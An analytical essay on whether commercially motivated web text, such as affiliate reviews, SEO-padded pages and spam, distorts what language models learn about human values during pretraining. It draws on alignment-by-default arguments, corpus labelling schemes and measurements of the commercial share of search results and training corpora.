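# Marketing, SEO and other commercial text in pretraining corpora as evidence of human values

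## Why the motives behind web text matter for what a language model learns

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a pretraining corpus, a large body of text taken mostly from the web. People wrote most of that text for one another, and some researchers expect a model that predicts it well to learn what people value. But some of the web exists because somebody earns money from it. Product reviews that pay a commission, articles shaped to rank in a search engine and headlines written to win clicks express preferences that their writers may not hold. Commercially motivated text here means text whose wording would differ if nobody earned money from a sale, a search ranking or a reader's attention. Whether it misleads a model about human values depends on how training works, what exactly those researchers claim, and how much a paid sentence can reveal about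 anybody's values.

### How developers train a language model

Before training, software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it. This sum does not measure whether a sentence is true or whether its writer meant it. A token of advertising copy counts as much as a token from a diary, unless the developers leave out or repeat one of the texts.

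This stage produces a base model, which Stefan Baack (2024) calls "essentially a massive token prediction machine" in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a report for the Mozilla Foundation. Given the first half of a sales pitch, a base model will tend to write the second half. It does not reliably follow instructions, so developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. In one common method, workers rank several responses to the same prompt, and developers train the model to give the kind of response that ranks highly.

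Pretraining uses far more text than post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly documented models, describes a pretraining mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and other sources. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for the same family's post-training, a ratio of roughly 130 to one. Even with much less text, post-training can have a large effect on the assistant's behaviour because it comes last and targets that behaviour directly.

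Much of the web text reaches developers through Common Crawl, the free public archive of web pages from which they build most open pretraining corpora. Gil Elbaz, who founded the nonprofit in 2007, had earlier co-founded Applied Semantics, whose technology went into Google AdSense, an advertising system that pays many web publishers. The archive holds more than 10 petabytes and grows by about one crawl a month; the latest, from October 2026, contains 2.16 billion pages. At least 30 of the 47 text-generating models that Baack reviewed, all published between 2019 and October 2023, used a filtered version of the archive, and more than 80% of the tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 came from it. Those counts describe an older generation of models and cover only what developers disclosed. OpenAI, for example, published nothing about GPT-4's training data.

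### Alignment by default

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue what people actually want. The hypothesis of alignment by default is that a model trained on enough human text learns a usable representation of human values without anyone having to write them down. John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) gave an early and careful statement of this hypothesis and argued for it using the example of trees.

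A simulation that tracked every molecule in a forest would contain everything there is to know about trees, yet nobody could easily point to the part that stands for "tree". Similarly, a molecular simulation of some humans would contain their values, but its predictive power alone wouldn't show where. In a range of real neural networks, however, a single neuron or a simple direction among a few neurons corresponds to "tree". Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to things far away and drops the rest, such as the exact pattern of the bark. A system with limited capacity predicts better if it uses such summaries. He thinks "human" is a natural abstraction too, with values as one component, much as a branching pattern is one component of a tree. On this basis he gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems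 ends up with a simple representation of human values.

Wentworth thought it much less likely that a system would act on that representation. Someone must still train the system to do things, using data about what people want, and such data is "at best a proxy for actual human values". He hoped the system would score well by using the representation it already had. For that to happen, the data must be good enough to make human values a useful guide, but poor enough that the system cannot work out how the data was produced and model that process instead. He gave this a 10–20% chance, assuming the representation exists, and gave the whole path about 10%. Wentworth's worry was about data collected for the later stage of training, but something like it applies to pretraining text as well. The process that produces a web page may include a commission, and modelling that process helps a system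 predict the page.

Harry Law's 2026 essay for the Cosmos Institute, *Alignment By Default?*, makes a more confident version of this argument. Law argues that pretraining gives a model a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do, what counts as a reasonable answer and how ideas like help and harm relate, and that post-training then selects from it. He cites a March 2026 study that tested how well base models and their post-trained versions predicted thousands of human decisions in strategic games. Base models were the better predictors in games of several rounds, by a ratio of nearly 10 to one, but the post-trained versions did better in one-shot games. This is decent evidence that pretraining captures a lot about human behaviour, but weaker evidence about values, since people retaliate in games and regret it afterwards.

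Law explains the prior by saying that the model learns from "text written by agents for whom those distinctions mattered". He grants that the result depends on the makeup of the corpus but does not pursue this, because he is arguing against the view that pretraining leaves a model neutral about values. Refuting that view would show that a corpus leaves some imprint, but not which one. His phrase is a fair description of a letter to a friend or a court judgment, but it is at least doubtful for a page whose author gets paid when the reader buys something.

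Critics mostly dispute that a model that represents human values will therefore act on them. In the online resources for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* compares a language model to an actress who learns to predict each individual drunk in a bar. She may get very good at it, and she can act drunk on request, but she does not become drunk, which would make her predictions worse. A companion page, *If AIs are trained on human data*, grants that human text makes human concepts more salient to a model but says "this doesn't help much" towards making the model care about them in the right way.

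Even people who are more impressed by current systems tend to distinguish knowing what humans value from caring about it. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones quite accurately, but said explicitly that he was not arguing it cared about human value. Adrià Garriga-Alonso goes further in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, claiming that models learn what is good and bad from pretraining and that later training quickly pushes them towards the good.

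Yudkowsky and Soares direct the actress comparison at people who hope that human text makes a model humane. If the comparison succeeds, it also gives some reason to doubt that sales text turns a model into a salesman. Someone who fears the influence of advertising but discounts the influence of the rest of the corpus needs to explain why the two differ.

### What a paid sentence is evidence of

A text's value signal is what a learner can infer from it about what people care about. The preferences a learner infers may be voiced or endorsed. A voiced preference is one the text expresses on its face, whoever holds it. An endorsed preference is one a person still stands by after informed reflection. Human text can teach a model human values in a worthwhile sense only if its voiced preferences at least roughly match the ones people endorse.

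An imaginary article called "The Best Headphones of 2026" is an affiliate review, which means that the publisher earns a commission when a reader follows a link and buys. The article recommends replacing last year's pair, which still works, and calls the new model "worth the upgrade". It clearly expresses a preference for upgrading, but owners of last year's pair may or may not endorse that preference.

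A sentence is evidence that people hold a value only to the extent that it is more likely to appear if they hold the value than if they don't. Suppose, using invented figures, that a learner starts out at 50% on whether owners, on reflection, stand by their decision to upgrade. A forum member with nothing to sell writes "worth the upgrade" with probability 0.6 if owners do stand by it and 0.1 if they don't, so reading the post moves the learner to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. A reviewer on commission has a reason to write the same sentence either way, with probability 0.95 if owners stand by the decision and 0.90 if they don't, so the review moves the learner only to about 51%.

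The learner makes a serious error if it reads the review as if the forum member had written it. Ten independent reviews should bring it to a probability of about 63%, but if it treats them as forum posts, it will arrive at odds of about sixty million to one.

Paid text is still evidence of what moves people to spend, because sellers have reason to pick appeals that work. An article that emphasizes comfort on long flights shows that many buyers want it, or at least that the publisher thinks they do. It doesn't show how far what moves people to spend overlaps with what they endorse.

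Language models are trained to predict the next word, and they can do this better if they pick up on signs that a page is a paid review, because paid reviews continue differently from forum posts. A good enough model might therefore represent a paid review of headphones as sales talk and not as evidence about headphone owners. This can only work if the training text contains those signs.

### The headphones article on its way into a corpus

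At the writing stage, the question is whether the author is sincere. She may have worn ten pairs for a month and loved the winner, in which case the commission changed little, or she may have rewritten the manufacturers' descriptions in an afternoon. The finished page can look much the same either way, and the commission alone does not show which happened.

The publisher also wants the page to rank. Search engine optimisation (SEO) means shaping pages so that search engines place them higher, for example by using headings that match what people type or by getting links from other sites. Because ranking makes money, many publishers produce much the same article. Law writes that a single post saying "taxes are dumb" encodes no moral philosophy, but a model trained on millions of such judgements learns to place "taxes" close to negative evaluation. If frequency has this effect, then whoever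 pays for a judgement to be repeated has some influence on what the model learns. A model can learn to place upgrading one's headphones close to positive evaluation simply because publishers earn a commission for praising upgrades but not for praising contentment with the old pair.

Pages get into Common Crawl mostly through links, and a high search ranking is not enough by itself. Common Crawl scores each domain by harmonic centrality, which adds up 1/d over all the other domains, where d is the number of links on the shortest path from the other domain to this one. A site one link away contributes 1, and a site two links away contributes ½. Common Crawl includes more pages from domains with higher scores. According to Baack, it chose this measure partly because its staff consider it better than the alternatives at avoiding spam, which is the one thing they also watch for by hand. Its director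 described a crawler stuck in "a bunch of junk pages trying to sell you blenders and stuff". The headphones article, by contrast, is a real page, perhaps on a well-known site with thousands of incoming links. Baack also reports that about half of each crawl consists of addresses that earlier crawls had already fetched, so a page like this may appear in the archive many times before corpus builders remove the duplicates.

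Some publishers now have a reason to want their text in training data. In 2025, Common Crawl's blog published a post titled "From SEO to AIO" (AI optimisation) on why businesses need their content in AI training data, and in 2026 Common Crawl offered search marketers a free guide to staying visible in the crawl. Someone writing a commercial article may therefore be writing for the model as well as for the shopper.

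Common Crawl then stores the page's original code in one file, metadata such as its links in another, and only the plain text in a third. The plain text omits the address behind the "check price" button, and with it the tag that would have identified the publisher to the shop. A line saying "we may earn a commission" survives if it was ordinary text on the page and no later cleaning step cuts it as boilerplate. Some clues to the motive therefore disappear while the praise stays. A quality filter, which is a rule or classifier, then decides which crawled pages enter the corpus. Baack found that the filters behind popular versions of Common Crawl often focused on removing pornography and leftovers such as menu items. A fluent, well-organised article about headphones is neither, and how much of this material better filters catch would have to be measured.

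Finally, the developers train a model on it, and the questions become how much the model absorbs and whether post-training undoes that. There is some evidence that what a model learns in earlier stages can last. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested the effect of text about AI systems. According to a summary by its researchers, adding more positive text about AI systems late in base-model training made models behave better, and the improvement persisted through post-training on over four million assistant examples. But a model could apply those documents to itself fairly directly because they described AI systems, whereas it might learn from the headphones article only how such articles are written.

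## What counts as commercially motivated text

The headphones article seems to count as commercially motivated text, but the definition compares it with a hypothetical page, the one its author would have written if no sale, ranking or click had earned anybody money. Applying the definition therefore requires deciding what else would stay the same. Researchers who label millions of pages can't imagine each one rewritten, so they rely on observable signs, such as a promotional tone or a commission link, and their labels often differ.

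### The page without the money

Taken literally, the comparison counts too much text as commercially motivated. The headphones article might not exist without commissions, but a newspaper's report of a murder trial might not exist without advertising either, and then there would be no text to compare. The comparison works better if we assume that the publisher stays in business and a foundation pays the same author the same amount whatever readers click, buy or share. We can then ask what she would write about the same subject for the same readers. The trial report would be much the same, perhaps with a duller headline. The headphones reviewer's verdict would probably stay the same too if she really wore ten pairs for a month, but most of her praise would probably disappear if she had just rewritten the manufacturers' descriptions in an afternoon.

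Text can be more or less commercially motivated, and how much depends on what one measures. Suppose a publisher adds 700 words on the history of headphones to a review so that it ranks higher in search results, bringing it to 1,000 words, but leaves the verdict alone. In another 1,000-word review, the publisher only changes "decent" to "superb". By word count, 70% of the first review is commercially motivated, compared with 0.1% of the second. But the one changed word is more misleading as evidence of what people care about, because it expresses a preference.

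Because the test judges documents one at a time, it also understates how far money shapes a corpus. A publisher could hire scrupulous reviewers and assign them only products that pay a commission. Every review might read exactly as it would have without the money, yet the site would contain a great deal about what to buy and nothing about keeping what readers already own.

### Who pays for what

Commercial texts differ in who pays and what the payment depends on. The examples in this table and the Corvane 3 headphones are invented.

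| Kind | Who pays, and for what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement or product page | The seller pays for copy that will bring sales | "Hear every breath. The Corvane 3, now £199." |
| Press release | A company pays publicists to win press coverage | "Corvane, the leader in immersive audio, today unveiled the Corvane 3." |
| Affiliate review | A shop pays the publisher when readers follow its links and buy | "The Corvane 3 is our top pick for most people. Check price." |
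| Sponsored article | A brand pays the publisher a fee to run the text | "Five ways to find calm on your commute, with Corvane" |
| Fake review | A seller pays somebody to pose as a customer | "Got these for my husband and he LOVES them!!" |
| Content-farm article | Advertisers pay for visits, so the publisher produces many cheap pages | "Can you wear headphones in the rain? Many people wonder about headphones and rain." |
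| Keyword-stuffed spam | Somebody earns from whatever traffic a search engine sends | "best headphones cheap headphones buy best cheap headphones online" |
| Engagement bait | Advertisers pay for views, so clicks and shares are worth money | "She put on her late father's headphones. Nobody was ready for what came next." |

How authors are paid affects what they have reason to change in a text. A publisher on commission has a reason to make buying sound sensible. A content farm funded by advertising may not care what its articles recommend as long as people visit. Keyword-stuffed pages are written almost entirely for search engines and contain very little that anyone could mistake for a value.

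Search rankings matter to most of these businesses. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024), a study of product reviews in search results, describes the resulting conflict of interest. Affiliate marketing depends on customers trusting the reviewer, but many people already trust their search engine and extend that trust to the reviewers it ranks highly. A reviewer can then earn more by working on the ranking than on the review.

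The categories also overlap. A content farm can publish affiliate reviews, and a respectable magazine can rent out part of its site for them. Bevendorff's team sorted the sites that appeared most often in their search results into seven classes, including authentic review sites, magazines that review products on the side, review content farms and review spam. Two of the researchers classified the sites independently and agreed on 76% of them. Seven of their disagreements were over whether a site was a content farm or a magazine, and five were over whether it was a content farm or spam. An automatic classifier reading one page is unlikely to do much better than two specialists looking at whole sites.

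### What the definition leaves out

Commercially motivated text can be well written. An agency may spend weeks on a single line of advertising, while a hobbyist with nothing to sell may post a thousand words without a paragraph break. Commercial text can also be true. "The Corvane 3 weighs 250 grams" may be accurate even if it was written to sell headphones, and a sincere forum member can be wrong about the battery. Much advertising, such as "hear every breath", isn't really true or false.

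Text can discuss commerce without trying to sell anything, as a court judgment on misleading advertisements or a history of the soap trade does. Even a product description can be neutral. The *X-GENRE Annotation Guidelines*, instructions for sorting web pages by genre, place product specifications under "Information/Explanation", a category for objective text meant to inform. A companion page, *Examples of Information / Explanation*, collects descriptions of products and services that count as information rather than promotion.

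People also use much the same persuasive techniques for reasons other than money. The Open University's course page *Informational appeals* describes factual, slice-of-life, demonstration and comparative appeals, and calls informational messages central to many non-profit and public-sector campaigns. Scientists promote their work too. *Hype Annotation Guidelines as used in submission to EACL 2026*, by Batalo, Shimomoto and colleagues, gives rules for deciding when an adjective in a biomedical paper is promotional. The adjective must express a value judgement, and if it is also hyperbolic, it counts as hype without further checks. The author of such a paper may hope for a grant, but she earns nothing from a sale, a ranking or a click. A classifier that relies on promotional tone could still rate her abstract as more like an advertisement than a calm affiliate review is.

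### Six hard cases

A review site might buy the products it covers, test each one for weeks and earn its income from commissions. If a foundation funded it instead, its test results and rankings would probably stay the same, though it might tell readers more often that what they already own is fine. So the commissions affect its text a little, mostly outside the test results.

A hobby blogger writes about her walking boots and later turns three product names into affiliate links. Her post is hardly commercial, however many links it contains, because she wrote the text before adding them. That changes if she starts choosing which boots to write about based on the commission the shop pays.

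A shop publishes a price list in order to sell, but that motive seems to have little effect on the wording. A clerk paid by a foundation instead of the shop would write "AA batteries, pack of four, £3.99" in nearly the same way, except perhaps for rounding the price to £4. Excluding price lists from commercially motivated text seems odd, but it matters little here because they express almost no preference that a learner could mistake for a value.

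A charity's appeal for money to dig wells counts as non-commercial persuasion. Money influences the wording, but a donation isn't a sale, and the staff may want the wells dug whether or not anyone pays them to write about it. The appeal becomes more commercial if the charity hires a fundraising firm for a percentage of the donations, because the firm then earns more when the text raises more.

A university course page contains both commercially motivated text and text that isn't. The university would still list the modules if it charged no tuition fees, but it probably wouldn't write "launch your career in one of Europe's most exciting cities".

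The last case is a recipe in which 1,200 words about a grandmother's kitchen come before the ingredients, because the publisher believes that long pages rank better. The belief has some support. Among the product-review results that Bevendorff and colleagues studied, higher-ranked pages had longer main text on average, though this doesn't show that length caused the ranking. The commercial motive may explain nine-tenths of the words on the recipe page without affecting how much butter the recipe calls for. But the padding can express values, as in "Nothing matters more than Sundays with family", and that sentence may be there mainly to make the page longer.

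### How researchers turn the notion into labels

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts pages by format, meaning their style, purpose and origin. Its scheme, WebOrganizer, assigns each page the most prominent of 24 formats. A large language model labeled a sample of pages using their text and web addresses, and the researchers trained a small classifier to imitate those labels. The classifier matched the large model about 92% of the time on pages where the large model was reasonably confident.

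Two of the formats are the most directly commercial. "Product Page" covers descriptions and promotions of a product or service "in a wider sense", such as university course descriptions. "Spam / Ads" covers spam, keyword stuffing, short advertisements and pages with no apparent purpose. Press releases go under "News (Org.)", along with blog posts by organisations, including government agencies. There is no format for affiliate reviews. "User Review" covers reviews posted by users on sites such as Yelp, so a publisher's "best headphones" article would more likely go under "Listicle", which covers articles written as lists.

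In the published WebOrganizer annotations, a page stuffed with phrases about enlargement pills received the label "Spam / Ads" with a probability of 93%, and a Hotels.com page about hotels with a gym in Wigan received "Product Page" with 96%. Both labels seem right. But the home page of a London wedding photographer, which promotes his services in the first person, received "Personal About Page" with 74%. That label fairly describes the page's format but hides its commercial purpose. An article giving five reasons to eat cottage cheese received "Listicle" with only 49% and "Nonfiction Writing" with 28%.

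Format says little about how strongly money has influenced a page. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, rate this directly. They trained small language models to annotate documents for 18 properties, one of which is commercial bias, the influence of commercial interests on a document's objectivity and informational value. It has five levels:

- **None:** no promotional language or commercial agenda, as in academic papers.
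- **Minimal:** products may appear, but the tone stays balanced. A product review with balanced analysis is one of the examples.
- **Moderate:** information mixed with promotion, as in a useful company blog or sponsored content "with actual value".
- **Heavy:** mainly promotion, including marketing articles disguised as information.
- **Pure marketing:** sales pages and brochures with no informational value beyond the promotion.

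An annotator considers whether the language is promotional, whether the text aims to inform or sell, whether it mentions drawbacks and alternatives, and how openly it pushes the reader to act. These clues are sensible, but they only capture visible commercial influence. A publisher who adds two harmless drawbacks to the headphones article may lower its commercial rating even though the commission influences the article as much as before.

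To check the ratings, Idahl and colleagues compared their models' annotations of 3,000 documents with those of Gemini-3-Pro, a much larger commercial model. High agreement would show that the small models apply the rubric much as Gemini does, but not that either correctly identified who was paid.

Bevendorff's team looked for more direct evidence of payment. They followed shortened links to their destinations, then compared every link address on a page with typical patterns from nine large affiliate networks, including Amazon Associates and eBay. If at least one link matched, they counted the page as using affiliate marketing. A match is good evidence that someone can earn a commission, but no evidence that the commission affected the text. The method also misses sponsorship fees and smaller networks, and it requires a page's original code, so it doesn't work on Common Crawl's plain text.

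Linguists have a fourth approach based on registers, which are varieties of text used in particular situations and for particular purposes. The *Web register annotation guidelines* of TurkuNLP, a language-technology group at the University of Turku in Finland, have annotators ask what a page is for. If it presents facts to persuade or market, it belongs to "informational persuasion", which has a subclass for descriptions with intent to sell. Under TurkuNLP's *Description with intent to sell*, the marketing must be overt but need not mention money, and even a library's book recommendation can qualify. A list of reasons why companies need a website also qualifies if the author is a company that builds websites.

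*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes web training data that its creators labelled with an automatic register classifier. They publish the classifier's confidence in each label, so users can set their own threshold for accepting it. A user who wants to isolate sales text needs the subclass label, because the broader class, informational persuasion, also includes newspaper editorials.

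### Where the labels disagree

The table below shows roughly how the published definitions would sort the six cases if applied by hand. Where it gives two labels, the definitions allow either.

| Case | Would the wording change without the money? | Format | Commercial bias | Affiliate link | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful testing site on commission | A little | Listicle or Nonfiction Writing | Minimal | Yes | Review |
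| Hobby blog with a few links | Hardly | Personal Blog | None or minimal | Yes | Narrative blog or review |
| Plain price list | Hardly | Structured Data or Content Listing | Minimal | No | Intent to sell or informational description |
| Charity appeal | Yes, but not because of a sale | No clear home | None or moderate | No | Other informational persuasion |
| University course page | In part | Product Page | Moderate | No | Intent to sell or informational description |
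| Recipe padded to rank | Most of the words | Tutorial | None or minimal | Only if it links to products | Recipe |

Link matching treats the testing site and the hobby blog as commercial, while the other schemes give both labels that don't suggest they are commercial. The other schemes are probably more accurate about the blog. Which approach is better for the testing site depends on whether one cares about its verdicts, which money barely influences, or its steady encouragement to buy something.

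The classification of the course page can depend on one line in the annotation instructions. Wettig and colleagues name course descriptions as an example of a product page, so the page is a product page under their scheme. TurkuNLP and the *X-GENRE Annotation Guidelines* both list course materials as informational. Lecture notes are course materials, but a page that recruits students is something else, so an annotator could reasonably label it informational or not.

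The commercial bias rubric gives conflicting guidance on the charity appeal. The charity has no commercial agenda, which points to "none", but the appeal's emotional language and donate button are what an annotator would look for in a sales page. The rubric has no example that resolves the conflict.

The recipe is the most worrying of the six because most of its words are there to make money and none of the schemes reliably flags it. The annotations by Idahl and colleagues could help if one uses more than the commercial bias rating. They rate information density separately and give SEO-optimised content as an example of "thin" text. But poorly edited writing is another example, so a low density rating doesn't establish a motive. Their writing quality scale is also a problem because it lists "SEO content" beside spam as unacceptable, and an annotator who judged the writing would be unlikely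 to give that rating to a fluent, tidy page written to rank well in search results.

These differences affect any estimate of how much commercial text a corpus contains. Adding up "Product Page" and "Spam / Ads" includes university courses and pages without a purpose but misses most commission-paid reviews and nearly all padded recipes. Counting affiliate links finds many of those reviews, but it also includes the hobbyist's link to boots and misses every ordinary advertisement.

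## How much of the web and of training corpora is commercial

Researchers who agree on what counts as commercial text can still report very different shares, because they divide by different totals. *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs Aug/Sept/Oct 2017* (Nagel, 2017), a post by a Common Crawl engineer that the organisation has since marked as obsolete, provides an extreme example. Nagel mapped the links between 5.1 billion hosts (addresses such as shop.example.com). He thought that half of them or more might belong to link spam, networks of sites that link to one another to look important. But the 300,000 spam domains he identified supplied less than 2% of the pages in the October 2017 crawl and less than 0.3% of its domains.

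For a language model, the commercial share of tokens matters more than the commercial share of pages, because training adds up prediction errors over tokens. The share in a cleaned corpus also matters more than the share in the raw crawl, because developers remove duplicates and junk before training. For what a model learns about a specific topic, such as headphones, the relevant figure is the commercial share among pages on that topic, which can be far higher than the overall share.

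What an estimate counts as SEO matters as much as the percentage it reports. Bevendorff and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, by Lewandowski and colleagues, that at least 80% of web pages use SEO. That estimate relies on signs such as SEO plugins and loading speed, so a hospital's page with a plugin can be counted along with a page stuffed with keywords. It is a good estimate of how many site owners care about search engines, but it doesn't measure how much of the wording would change if no money were involved.

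### A year of searches for the best product

Bevendorff's team measured how commercial search results are for queries about the "best" product of a given type. They took product categories from two public lists, dropped unsuitable ones such as live animals and aeroplanes, and put "best" in front of the rest to make 7,392 queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". Between August 2022 and September 2023, they repeatedly collected the top 20 unpaid results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results. Each round produced about 148,000 results.

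As a baseline, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks pages by how well their words match the query and ignores most of what Google considers. The search covered ClueWeb22, a collection of 200 million popular web pages. The team then examined 79 million English pages from the collection directly, whatever their subject.

| Where the pages came from | Pages with an affiliate link | Pages that look like reviews |
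|---|---|---|
| Google, via Startpage | 29% | 54% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% |
| ClueWeb22 as a whole | 2.35% | 7% |

The review column is rough because the researchers searched page headings for phrases such as "top picks", a method that agreed with their own judgement on 79% of a test sample of 200 pages. The affiliate column is probably too low throughout because it covers only nine networks.

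According to the paper's abstract, most search results use affiliate marketing, but none of these figures reaches half. The claim may still hold for reviews alone. If every affiliate page among Google's results were a review, about 54% of reviews (29 of every 54) would carry affiliate links. The same calculation gives at most 71% for Bing.

Affiliate links are about 12 times as common in Google's results as in ClueWeb22. ChatNoir, a research engine, searches ClueWeb22, and 18% of its results had affiliate links, nearly eight times the share in the whole collection. Publishers have no reason to optimise for ChatNoir, although keyword-heavy pages may do well on it by accident. Much of the concentration therefore seems to come from what people search for. People who write about the best anvils, for example, are unusually likely to earn a commission when a reader buys one. The further rise to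 29% on Google and 42% on Bing may come from SEO, but both engines also search far more pages than ChatNoir does, which could affect the comparison.

A pretraining corpus has no search ranking, so a model trains on the pages it contains however low Google would rank them. ChatNoir's 18% is therefore probably a better guide to training data than Google's 29%. But 18% understates how commercial the results are, because half of the 30 sites that ChatNoir returned most often were web shops, which sell directly and have little use for affiliate links.

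A commercial share that looks negligible across a corpus can thus be a large share of what the corpus contains on a purchasing question. Since 2.35% is an average, the share on other subjects must be lower on average. Commissions might therefore strongly influence what a model learns about what people want to own, while barely affecting what it learns about how people treat their neighbours. Averaging over both subjects underestimates the problem where it is worst.

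Among the sites that appeared most often in the results, the researchers classed 11 of 45 on Google as review content farms or spam, compared with 23 of 62 on Bing and 28 of 62 on DuckDuckGo. They found only one authentic review site among Google's 45. These are counts of sites, not results, so a spam site with a thousand pages has the same weight as one with fifty.

Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking during the year-long study. The updates of August and September 2022 together had the largest effect, and several spam sites disappeared from the results entirely. Between updates, however, pages with many affiliate links slowly recovered. On Bing, the 95th percentile of affiliate links per page fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023 but remained fairly high. Bevendorff and colleagues conclude that the updates help for a while, but that neither search engines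 nor spammers win.

This temporary help may do little to improve training data. When Google demotes a spam site, searchers stop finding it, but any copy that Common Crawl has made stays in the archive. Most of the spam sites in the study had stopped working by the last round of collection, but a developer who combines many years of crawls could still be training on them.

### Shares in a cleaned corpus

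Wettig and colleagues give shares by page format for an actual training corpus. They started with 1.64 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, removed noisy pages with simple rules, then removed duplicates, which left 200 billion tokens. They labelled the pages before applying any quality filter, so the shares below describe the text that such a filter would receive. The last four rows are for comparison.

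| Format | Share of tokens | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Product Page | 11.5% | 23.0 billion |
| News (Org.) | 3.4% | 6.8 billion |
| Listicle | 3.1% | 6.2 billion |
| Spam / Ads | 2.2% | 4.4 billion |
| User Review | 1.9% | 3.8 billion |
| Personal Blog | 22.9% | 45.8 billion |
| News Article | 9.0% | 18.0 billion |
| Knowledge Article | 3.6% | 7.2 billion |
| Academic Writing | 2.7% | 5.4 billion |

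Product pages supply nearly twice as many tokens as encyclopedia-style articles and academic writing together. Product pages plus spam and advertisements come to 13.7%, and adding listicles and news from organisations brings the total to 20.2%. The formats include university course pages but miss padded recipes and some affiliate reviews, so these figures aren't lower and upper bounds. About a seventh to a fifth of the tokens seems a fair working estimate for text in openly commercial formats. This estimate doesn't measure how much of that text has a value signal distorted by money, because a product page may be mostly dimensions and prices.

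The labels also add some error. The large model that Wettig's team used as a teacher was at least 75% confident about the format of only 79% of pages, and even on those pages the small classifier was only about 80% accurate on its worst format. Errors matter most for small categories. For example, "Spam / Ads" makes up 2.2% of the text, and if the classifier wrongly put 1% of all other text there, those mistakes would account for almost half of the category.

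The commercial share of the raw crawl could be quite different. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger corpus and reports how much each cleaning step removed. The corpus began as 248.4 billion documents from 101 crawls. More than 70% of these were exact or near copies, and removing them left 70.5 billion. Keeping only English left 34.8 billion, and a set of quality rules left 23.6 billion.

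Removing copies probably lowers the share of product pages. Suppose 200 shops paste in the manufacturer's description of the Corvane 3 headphones and add very little. Hojel and colleagues treat two pages from the same crawl as near copies if their sets of short word sequences overlap by about 70%, so deduplication might reduce the 200 pages to one. Two hundred forum posts about the same headphones would nearly all survive, because their authors used their own words. But so would 200 affiliate reviews if each publisher paid somebody to paraphrase the description, and publishers who want to rank in search results already have a reason to avoid obvious copying.

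Hojel's team also labelled each of the 23.6 billion documents by type, with categories for promotion and for online shops, so anyone can count pages in their corpus as well as tokens. By the team's count, mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl, and several research groups have built elaborate systems to find it, while product pages are common enough to find without one.

### From a share of pages to a share of tokens

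The 2.35% for affiliate links is a share of pages, whereas the 11.5% for product pages is a share of tokens. To compare them, one has to know how long the pages are:

token share = page share × (average length of affiliate pages ÷ average length of all pages)

Essential-Web has 24 trillion tokens in 23.6 billion documents, an average of about 1,020 tokens per page. The results that Bevendorff's team collected give a rough estimate of the length of affiliate pages. Their main text averaged between 1,200 and 2,000 words, depending on rank. Taking 1,600 words and assuming four tokens for every three words gives about 2,130 tokens. Affiliate pages' share of tokens is then 2.35% × 2,130 ÷ 1,020, or about 4.9%, roughly double their share of pages.

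This estimate assumes that ClueWeb22 pages are about as long as Essential-Web pages, that cleaning removes affiliate pages at the same rate as other pages, and that affiliate pages in general are as long as those that rank well for "best" queries. The last assumption is doubtful because longer pages ranked higher in the study, so ordinary affiliate pages are probably shorter. If affiliate pages average 800 words, the token share falls to about 2.5%. This calculation can therefore only narrow the share to between 2.5% and 5%.

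For product pages, the correction may well go the other way. If they are half as long as the average page, 11.5% of tokens corresponds to 23% of pages. A person opening random documents from the corpus would then see a much larger share of commercial text than the share of tokens that counts toward a model's training loss.

### Differences between languages

Most of these figures describe English text. According to Nagel's lecture slides *Common Crawl* (2023), English made up about 47% of the archive's pages in 2022, followed by Russian at 6% and German at just under 6%. The English share is partly a result of how the crawler is set up. It runs from a data centre in Virginia and sends requests with English set as the preferred language, so a multilingual site, such as a hotel chain's, may return its English pages.

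Idahl and colleagues also rated documents in six other languages (German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish) from FineWeb-2, a multilingual corpus. Of the properties they compared, commercial bias and information density varied most between languages, while educational value and signs of reasoning were more uniform. FineWeb-2's creators processed every language in the same way, so Idahl and colleagues think the differences probably come from what people publish in each language. This is plausible, since large international shops may translate their catalogues into a language with few speakers even if relatively few hobbyists write in it.

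The differences between languages could also come from the language model that assigned the ratings, a possibility Idahl's team partly acknowledges. Such models are less reliable judges in some languages than in others. A model that misses understatement in Finnish advertising would make the Finnish web look less commercial than it is. Human ratings of a few hundred documents in each language would help separate the two explanations. Until someone collects them, it seems safer to conclude that an English figure shouldn't stand in for other languages than to rank the languages.

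### How Common Crawl chooses its pages

All of these corpus shares also depend on which pages Common Crawl fetched. In 2023 a typical crawl captured about 3 billion pages, which linked to more than 25 billion different addresses. Until 2012 Common Crawl chose pages using PageRank, which scores a page by the number and importance of the pages that link to it. From 2013 it relied mainly on lists of addresses donated by the search engine blekko, partly to avoid spam and what it called "the influence of excessive SEO". Since 2017 it has used harmonic centrality, which scores a domain by how few links separate it from all the others.

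Nagel explains that a domain's score determines its budget, the maximum number of addresses the crawler may sample from it. In 2022 the limit was 35 million addresses for each of the top domains and 1,000 for each domain that ranked below 64 millionth or that the crawler had never seen. Limits for the domains in between followed a logarithmic scale. Common Crawl computes the scores from three monthly crawls and uses them to guide the next three.

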